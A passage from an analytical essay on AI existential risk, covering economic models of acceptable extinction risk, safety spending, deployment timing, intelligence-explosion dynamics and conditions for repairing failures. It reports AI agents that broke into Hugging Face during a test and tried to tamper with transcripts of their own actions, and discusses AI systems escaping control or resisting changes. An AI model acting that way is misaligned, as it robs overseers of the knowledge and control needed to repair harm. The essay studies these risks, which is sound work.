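| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If welfare has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk, because it gives people more years of life, which are what extinction would take away. So the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

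Jones also tries giving the future more weight. With infinite consumption and *γ* = 2, this lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if it does, because future generations would live longer too. He illustrates this with a world in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian who counts only total welfare would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in return. I doubt many people would take that gamble, and the result seems a better reason to question this way of adding up welfare than to accept the risk.

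The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points out that many people disagree, and that their view would lower the acceptable risks. He leaves out safety research and the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower.

### How much to spend on safety

Two later works directly address the question about safeguards. Both use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use figures of about that size.

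Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

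*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180. Taking *η* as 0.01 and *δ* as 1%, Jones gets 1.8%.

His full model gives much larger numbers. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the runs it was zero because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These figures don't count future generations.

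The 15.8% doesn't fit the paper's starting value of life. At the paper's figure of $85,000 for GDP per head, it comes to about $134,000 a person over ten years. That spending lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is a mismatch of units, since the March 2025 version of the model seems to measure the value of life in single years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. If so, the simulations also overstate the best amount. On the main case's own assumptions, the first dollar spent buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount would be zero. At a 5% risk, the lower of two median estimates that Jones quotes from a survey of AI researchers, it would buy about two dollars' worth. Heavy spending may still be right, but only if the risk is higher or the measures more effective than the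 main case assumes. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones says he can't name the exact amount.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They think an argument based on the vast number of people who might one day live would require sacrifices that voters would never accept.

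Shulman and Thornley begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

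They then propose a set of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

1. A reduction of 0.1 points saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
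2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The measures therefore pass the test on deliberately cautious assumptions. On the assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

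The figure of 0.1 points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that might be ours, and find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They have firmer evidence for pandemics, which have a historical record that AI catastrophes lack. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

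Most of the $400 billion is for biological threats, and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Using the same cautious values, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it had about a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. This seems to me the strongest result in either work, because even someone who thinks Ord's 10% is far too high can accept it.

The two works differ mainly on how much safety spending reduces risk. In Jones's main case, spending $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's US GDP, would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points. That is a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley expect from their measures. Their measures also cover pandemics and nuclear war, which may explain part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much safety spending lowers the risk from AI.

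Their figures also let us calculate the break-even point with real numbers. If a 0.1-point reduction in this year's risk is worth $1.27 trillion to Americans, a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,400 cancels all $172 billion of consumer surplus from chatbots. Counting AI's other benefits would raise the break-even point, but those benefits would have to be very large to raise it to 1%.

### The cost of delay

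Safeguards that slow AI down also do harm, because people whom a more advanced AI might have saved die in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligent AI might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient who might die in surgery but will die of severe heart disease without it, rather than to playing Russian roulette.

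In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence keeps their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That number depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With the 3% discount rate in Bostrom's middle case, the same comparison gives about 44%. It would give 33% if future years counted in full but the AI added only 20 years of life. Both are still enormous risks, but they are the most one should accept if the only alternative is never to build the system.

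In practice people could also wait while researchers make it safer. Bostrom works out the best delay, *t*\*, for a system with a starting risk *p*₀:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the AI (1 in 40) and *m*₁ is the rate after it (1 in 1,400). People die during each year of waiting, so waiting makes sense only while the risk from AI is falling fast enough to make up for those deaths. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under the formula, the best wait is a little over nine years, and the risk at launch is about 19%. If safety work removes half each year, the best wait is just under four years, and the risk at launch is about 3%.

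The formula makes short delays look more harmful than they are. It uses a death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, but 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model also spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of several years. If the formula used the actual death rate and safety work removed a tenth of the risk each year, society should wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%, not 19%.

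Bostrom recommends moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers will learn most once they have the actual system to test. He warns that governments might exempt military projects from a pause, developers might move to less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress could also be more abrupt when it ended.

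All this counts only the interests of people now alive, among whom the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he would not argue that counting only these interests is the correct moral stance. Leaving out future people matters a great deal, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. In Jones's model, if AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

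The argument from delay applies to measures that slow development, not to safety research that runs alongside it, which Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund. Bostrom's own formula strongly supports that research. In the example above, faster safety work cut the wait by more than half and the risk at launch by more than four-fifths.

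## The case that AI is nearing a level at which repair fails

Jones and Bostrom treat the chance of extinction as a number to put into a formula. They leave it to others to explain how AI could do damage that nobody can repair. One way to explain it is to start from the conditions under which repair works:

1. People can repair a failure only if their institutions still function, they have enough time, they know what happened, and they control the systems involved.
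2. A capable enough AI could remove any of these conditions.
3. The conditions held in the failures that people have repaired so far. Those repairs therefore don't show that people could repair a failure in which the conditions are missing.

This conclusion makes the record of past repairs less reassuring, but it doesn't show that any future failure will be beyond repair. Anyone who claims that has to show that AI is close to removing one of the conditions for repair, and that people wouldn't find a way to repair the harm without it.

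### What repair depends on

Suppose again that attackers encrypt a hospital's records and technicians restore them within three weeks. The technicians succeed because the hospital can still pay its staff and suppliers, other hospitals can take its patients in the meantime, the attackers didn't touch the backup, and nobody is re-encrypting the files. If any of these conditions is missing, the same technicians may fail.

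AI could leave people less time for repair by speeding up damage more than it speeds up repair. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of a virus and a vaccine. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while a vaccine must be manufactured, delivered and given to each patient. They expect less of a mismatch in computer security, where attack and defence are both largely digital, although they concede that a defender's own organisation may slow its response. If they are right, cyberattacks are among the harms that people are most likely to repair in time, and the worry about irreparable harm is better founded for biological weapons.

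To repair harm, people also need to know what happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions. An AI that succeeded could leave technicians unable to tell which backup was clean. People can also lose knowledge without being deceived. Chan and colleagues warn that people may lose the expertise they need to find and fix faults in new AI systems if AI systems do most of the work of building them.

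Control can be harder to keep than it sounds, even when an operator can cut the power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that an off switch is a good safeguard for a model that runs on known machines. It helps less if copies are running in several countries. An operator may also not dare to switch a system off because a payment network depends on it and nobody has kept an alternative running.

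Institutions matter because large repairs take many people working together. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that after a disaster, a society might still have its equipment, experts and knowledge but be unable to get them where they are needed. For example, a power cut can bring down the phone network, which slows the engineers trying to restore the power.

Of the examples above, AI systems have tried only the tampering with transcripts. The others describe what could happen. The point about past repairs is better supported, and in the extreme case it is true by definition. Nobody could survive human extinction to record it, so every disaster in the history books is one that some people survived.

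### What counts as beyond repair

Most people who make this argument worry about an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows Ord in defining this as an event that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Bostrom's older definition refers to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so human extinction might not count if some successor to humanity flourished.

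Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes:

- **Human extinction.** No human being is left alive.
- **Irreversible collapse of civilisation.** People survive but have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a civilisation with a worthwhile future. It needn't resemble today's.
- **Permanent disempowerment.** People may be numerous and even rich, but they have lost all meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with any realistic means of getting it back.

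All three are permanent, and permanence is much harder to establish than great damage. A disaster that killed several billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild and still ran their own affairs. Even a century without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible.

The recoverability threshold is the level of AI capability beyond which people could no longer repair some failures. It depends on social conditions as well as on the AI. A country that has kept paper records and trained staff can survive losing an AI system, while the same loss would ruin a country without them. A society could therefore cross the threshold without any improvement in AI if it stopped maintaining its alternatives.

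### The sudden route

An AI failure could be irreparable if it were so large and fast that people had no time to respond. Examples might include an attack with a biological weapon, or a group of AI systems that escape from their operators and can't be caught. Today's systems don't seem able to cause a failure on that scale, so the argument depends on how quickly they might improve.

Chan and colleagues argue that AI systems might improve very quickly through an "intelligence explosion", in which they take over AI research and make years of progress in months or less. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic also signed it, in a personal capacity according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). People at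 these companies see evidence that outsiders can't, but they also gain commercially if others believe their products will soon be immensely powerful.

The proposed mechanism is a loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. The paper concentrates on software because a better program can be used in the research almost at once, whereas new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

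The paper estimates that the loop could involve the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands. The calculation uses the paper's estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. It assumes that AI systems match human experts and cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI leaves no computing power for its customers.

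More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Let *A* be the quality of AI software. In the paper's model, once AI does all the research,

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Here *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Progress accelerates if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

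Chan and colleagues take their numbers from a study by Ho and Whitfill of three subfields of AI research, in which *λ* averages 1.40 and *β* 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months at today's pace. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now.

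The paper makes clear that this is a rough estimate. The central estimates of *r* for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of them the 90% range extends well below 1, where there would be no explosion. The data also come from years in which companies were adding computing power very fast. Some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from more chips, in which case the true *r* is lower. Other omissions bias the estimates downward. For instance, most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

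The model also breaks down soon after the 17 months. If the doublings keep getting shorter at the same rate, infinitely many more will occur in less than two further months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that infinite progress is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that the usual models neglect the time it takes to go once round the loop. Growth can't run away to infinity unless that time falls rapidly towards zero.

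The same problem affects a tenfold acceleration, even though that doesn't need infinite growth. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the calculation above, the third doubling takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Developers would have to make most of their improvements without training a new model from scratch, or train much faster. The paper suggests both, but says nobody knows how far either can go. Experiments may be another obstacle. If they need ever more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion.

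The paper therefore shows that an intelligence explosion is credible, but not that it is likely. Its claim that an explosion is near rests partly on how fast AI is taking over research. Anthropic, for example, reports that the share of its research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

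### What an explosion would do to repair

An intelligence explosion would not itself be a catastrophe, and it could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, the benefit that matters most in Jones's and Bostrom's calculations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, also mentions longer lives and material abundance but is mainly about the challenges of such rapid progress. If decades of discoveries arrive within a few years, the hazards that come with them will too, and people will have less time to learn from one hazard before they face the next.

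Chan and colleagues describe two further effects, each of which affects a condition for repair. The first is a loss of control. Without proper supervision, AI systems might plant flaws in the systems they help to build, or escape and keep running on computers that their operators can't reach. GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, summarizes the paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which warns that superintelligent systems might "irreversibly escape human control". Repair would then be difficult because the cause of the damage would still be active and might resist.

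An intelligence explosion could also weaken institutions. Courts, parliaments and rival states can restrain a powerful actor only while that actor can't easily outwit them. During an explosion, a company or government with a modest lead in AI might turn it into a decisive one. A rival that expected this might start a war to prevent it.

Some researchers think the danger is close. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so his change of mind deserves attention. But it is one person's judgement, and "meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%.

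The last part of the argument is the least developed. Chan and colleagues write many pages on how fast AI might improve but only a few sentences on how escaped systems would marginalise humanity or drive it extinct. For that they cite earlier work, including a 2024 article in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and others.

### From a failure to a permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to check whether such an argument is complete. They break the route to an existential catastrophe into a chain:

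1. AI contributes to a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.
6. Survivors fail to preserve or restore what they need.
7. The loss is permanent.

They mainly warn that each step needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI can break into a power company supports the first step and perhaps the second, but it isn't evidence that power would fail across a continent, let alone that people could never restore it. In models of linked networks, a failure in one network can spread to another and back, which makes the third step plausible in principle. Whether real power and phone networks behave that way depends on how engineers have connected them and what backup they have. The order of the steps isn't fixed, since some failures could skip one.

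The same paper describes a gap between capability and control:

*G* = capability − control

Capability here means what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and control means people's ability to test, monitor, restrict and stop them. If capability grows faster than control, *G* widens. Sienicki and Sienicki treat *G* as a way of thinking rather than a number, because nobody has a scale on which to measure both quantities. They add that a widening gap may be harmless if the safeguards had a large margin to begin with, and that even a gap that stays the same may be dangerous if the safeguards were never good enough.

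They then separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that it is permanent. In simplified notation,

probability of an existential catastrophe = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + *d*

where *p* is the probability that AI contributes to a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if that happens, and *d* is the probability of reaching one of them without any such catastrophe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 10%, *Q* is 95% and *d* is 0.2%. The total is 0.7%. Better preparation for recovery that raised *Q* to 97.5% would lower it to 0.45%, as would halving *p*. Neither would reduce *d*, which covers the case in which people lose control of their future without a disaster.

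The formula also shows that a good record of recovery can be misleading, and that *Q* alone is a poor measure of safety. If 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and 10 of those catastrophes are permanent, people recover from 90% of catastrophes. If a new safeguard then prevents 80 of the recoverable catastrophes and 2 of the permanent ones, people recover from only 10 of the remaining 18, or 56%, even though they are safer than before.

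Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimate of *p*, *Q* or *d*, and they deny that a high test score could show that AI has crossed an existential threshold. A test measures what a model can do, but the threshold also depends on what people allow the model to do, which safeguards work, and what would be left afterwards. The framework therefore can't show that repair is close to failing, but it does show where the evidence is weakest, which for the sudden route is at the sixth and seventh steps.

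### The gradual route

Ord has described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out "accumulative" catastrophes, in which many smaller disruptions slowly wear down society's resilience until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. A healthier society might have survived the same shock.

The smaller disruptions are mostly familiar ones, including false information, loss of privacy, biased decisions, malicious use, AI systems that nobody is accountable for, and damage to political and economic stability. Many researchers treat these separately from existential risk. Hinton, for instance, has said that his concerns differ from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, this separation is a mistake, and harms that most people regard as limited could be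 the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh compares the buildup of harms from AI to climate change, where each emission is tiny but the total is large. Carbon dioxide builds up because much of it stays in the air for centuries, but harms from AI may not persist in the same way. They build up only if people fail to repair them or repair them too slowly.

Repair could fail even if every incident is repairable, because incidents could happen faster than people can repair them. Suppose a country has an AI-related incident every 10 days, and one team of experts that needs 20 days to repair each. After 200 days there have been 20 incidents, and the team has repaired 10. The wait for a repair also grows, from 20 days for the first incident to 210 days for the twentieth, which the team finishes repairing on day 400. A hospital that could manage without its records for three weeks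 may not manage for seven months.

Adding a second team at this point only stops the backlog from growing. A third would take another 200 days to clear it. The problem is harder if unrepaired incidents also slow repairs. For example, if each waiting incident adds one day to every repair, then with 10 waiting, a repair takes 30 days and the country needs three teams just to keep up.

Writers on global risk use the word "polycrisis" for several crises that interact and do more harm together than they would separately. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two causes. One failure can lead to another, as when a power cut stops the phones, or several systems can fail at once because they share a weakness, such as reliance on the same AI model.

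Shared weaknesses can do great damage without raising the average number of failures. Suppose each of ten hospitals has a 10% chance of losing its computers each year. The average is one failure a year whether the hospitals use ten different systems or the same one. With different systems, the failures usually come one or two at a time, and the other hospitals can take the patients. With a shared system, all ten hospitals fail together in one year out of ten on average, and none fail in the other years. An analyst who adds up each hospital's average losses separately would miss this difference.

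The gradual route can happen without any incidents. Gradual disempowerment, a term that Jan Kulveit and co-authors popularized in 2025, means that people lose influence bit by bit as they hand decisions to AI. For example, a tax office might let an AI assess returns because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. If the office then stopped training assessors and the experienced ones retired, after twenty years nobody there could check the AI's work or do it by hand. Each decision would have been sensible, and nothing would have failed that people could repair. If courts, ministries, banks and armies all did the same, people might keep their formal authority but have no practical way to use it.

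Chan and colleagues also describe a political danger. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. As AI does more of the state's work, fewer people can stop a takeover by refusing.

Permanence is again hard to establish. The tax office could train new assessors, slowly and at great expense. The loss would be permanent only if something prevented this, such as rulers who benefit from the arrangement or AI systems that resist changes to it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist that dependence on AI isn't disempowerment as long as people can still withdraw from it. The accumulative hypothesis has a similar gap. It explains why a shock might do much more damage than usual when institutions are already weakened, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

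### Whether repair can grow with the damage

The simplest objection to this argument is that too many of its steps are conjectures, and its proponents concede much of this. Chan and colleagues note that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments to finish, suppliers to deliver and regulators to approve. These delays would postpone some dangers, but they would also slow repairs that need factories and laboratories.

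Another reply is that people can increase their capacity for repair. In the backlog example, a government could hire more teams, or AI could cut the time for each repair from 20 days to 5. One team could then handle twice as many incidents as occur. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy developed standards and institutions to manage their hazards, but answer that institutions can improve and still fall behind. Those fields show that people can adapt, but not that they will do so in time for a technology that may develop much faster than aircraft did.

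Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may do serious and lasting damage to equality, the free press and democratic institutions. Their main disagreement is over whether this would amount to an existential catastrophe, which they doubt. In the formula above, someone who agrees with them could assign a high probability to severe harm and a very low one to permanent harm. An intelligence explosion would remove much of their reason for confidence, because it is the kind of discontinuity for which Narayanan makes an exception.

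Both sides also agree on some of what governments should do. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, and governments to prepare emergency plans and medical defences. These measures would fit easily into Narayanan and Kapoor's programme of resilience. The two sides disagree about proposals to limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, or to let authorities halt particular experiments. Chan and colleagues concede that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one, and that delay has its own drawbacks. They still want the measures ready in advance, because they calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, and legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

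## Where the sum of benefits and harms breaks down

Critics object to treating a disaster that nobody can repair as just another loss to be multiplied by its probability in a cost-benefit analysis. They say this ignores the value of waiting, lets a few extreme outcomes dominate the total, hides how a small yearly risk builds up, relies on probabilities that nobody knows, and overlooks who gains and who loses. Better calculations account for the value of waiting and the buildup of yearly risk, but they help much less with unknown probabilities and do almost nothing for the people who lose.

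### Waiting before a choice that nobody can undo

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists first worked it out for land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded that the best policy usually places some restrictions on projects that may permanently damage nature. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He found that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner cares only about the average result.

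Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a new AI system. Deploying it now brings a benefit of 10 this year. Next year, there is a 90% chance of a benefit of 50 and a 10% chance of a loss of 200.

| What happens | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to undo it | 10 + 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 | 35 |
| Wait a year and learn whether the system is harmful | 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 | 45 |
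| Deploy now, and undo it if the system proves harmful | 10 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 | 55 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 | 25 |

A planner who works only with averages compares 35 for deploying now with 25 for waiting, and deploys now. This is the mistake Henry described, because it counts only the year of benefit lost by waiting. If the government will learn the truth during that year, waiting is worth 45. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* separates the value of the information from the effect of postponement. Here the information is worth 20 and postponement loses 10, so waiting gains 10 overall.

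Waiting isn't always better. If the chance of harm were below 5%, the government should deploy immediately, because the 10 it would gain this year would exceed the expected loss it would avoid by waiting. The value of waiting also depends on how reliably testing reveals harm. If a year of testing would reveal a harmful system only half the time, waiting would be worth 35, the same as deploying now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance.

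The table also shows how much repair is worth. If engineers could make the deployment reversible, its value would rise from 35 to 55. But the government could get 45 by waiting, so it should pay the engineers at most 10.

One reply is that waiting can be irreversible too. Patients who die during Bostrom's delay can't be brought back, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, counts money sunk in an investment as irreversible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

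All of this is consistent with expected value reasoning, since the 45 is itself an expected value. The error is to compare deploying now only with never deploying, which ignores that people might know more next year.

### How slowly to adopt a transformative technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the argument from a single decision to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, and some sectors that have switched by then can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The sectors where the damage would be smallest should therefore switch first, and the others later.

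In one example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the new technology can't abandon it. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60.

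Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the damage it can do grows with its abilities and because more of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds only if a disaster would do more damage in each sector than the technology does good. In sectors where the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

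The 40-year figure is an illustration, and part of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old. Under the model's formula, no sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower case. If the new technology started out more than 25% better, the safest sectors should switch immediately.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replies that some harms appear only in use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but does damage of 100 a period if it is harmful. Without any learning, society should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 10%. If using AI everywhere reveals whether it is harmful, and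 people can then remove it, adoption is worthwhile up to about 18%, ignoring discounting. Between 10% and 18%, society accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful. A formula in Gans's manuscript gives a limit of 22% because of a sign error. At a 20% chance of harm, adoption loses 10 on average in the first period and gains only 8 in the second.

In Gans's model, if nobody can remove the AI and the chance of harm is 10%, society should adopt it in half of the possible uses. That gives people an even chance of discovering a harmful system in time to keep it out of the other half.

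Which assumption fits depends on the harm. A laboratory test can show whether a model finds security flaws, but probably can't show what ten years of AI companionship do to teenagers. Laboratory tests can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves suggest that early use in a few sectors might be a worthwhile experiment. A limited release that people can withdraw is consistent with both economic models. A full release of an open-weight model is much harder to justify under either, because nobody can recall it if it proves harmful.

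### When the worst cases dominate

Suppose the world has a 10% chance each year of an AI accident that costs $1 billion. That adds $100 million to the expected annual loss. Suppose also that an accident ten times as costly is always twenty times less likely. A $10 billion accident then adds $50 million, a $100 billion accident adds $25 million, and the total stays below $200 million, however large the accidents get.

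If an accident ten times as costly is only five times less likely, the contributions instead double at each step, from $100 million to $200 million to $400 million and so on. The worst accident on the analyst's list then accounts for over half of the total, and adding a still worse one more than doubles it. The total keeps growing as worse accidents are added, unless something limits their size.

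In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed how a whole cost-benefit analysis could break down. He called the result the dismal theorem. With limited data, nobody can rule out very bad outcomes, so their probability falls only slowly as they get worse, which statisticians call a fat tail. Losing a dollar also hurts people more the poorer they are, and in the formulas economists often use, that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite, and society should pay almost any price to reduce it.

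William Nordhaus, another economist who worked on climate change, replied that the theorem needs strong forms of both assumptions, because the expected loss is finite if the tail is thinner or if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Taken literally, the theorem also implies that people should give up nearly everything to remove a minute chance of ruin, such as a one-in-a-trillion chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth. Weitzman didn't recommend that. He thought the practical lesson was that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst caps the worst loss.

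For AI, Nordhaus is right about the theorem if the analyst counts only people alive now. Valuing about 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives a maximum loss of $80 quadrillion, which is enormous but finite. Jones's models also treat death as a finite loss, so they give usable answers. If the analyst also counts every future generation that might otherwise live, the maximum loss is many times higher and very hard to estimate.

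Weitzman's practical point still holds, because nobody can measure how fat the tail is for AI. Statisticians can fit a curve to the sizes of past terrorist attacks and extend it to larger ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that this wouldn't work for deaths caused by AI, because there are too few to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people worry about. An estimate of AI's total expected harm is therefore of little use unless the analyst states the worst case it includes. For the same reason, limiting how large an accident can get may be worth far more than the effect on ordinary accidents suggests.

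### One per cent a year

A society might reasonably accept a 1% risk of ruin once. If it accepts that risk every year for 50 years, its chance of ruin is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

A country that suffers ten repairable cyberattacks has to pay for ten repairs, but it keeps its future benefits. Ruin can happen only once, but it takes away all the benefits of later years, so an analyst who counts only the year in which it happens will greatly underestimate the loss. Jones avoids this error in his first model by treating extinction as the loss of all remaining years of life.

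The figure of 39.5% depends on the yearly risk staying the same and on each year being independent of the one before. Either could be wrong:

| Yearly risk | Chance of ruin within 50 years |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 39.5% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every ten years | 13.5% |
| Starts at 1% and doubles every ten years | 99% |
| Starts at about 1%, on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions | 18% |

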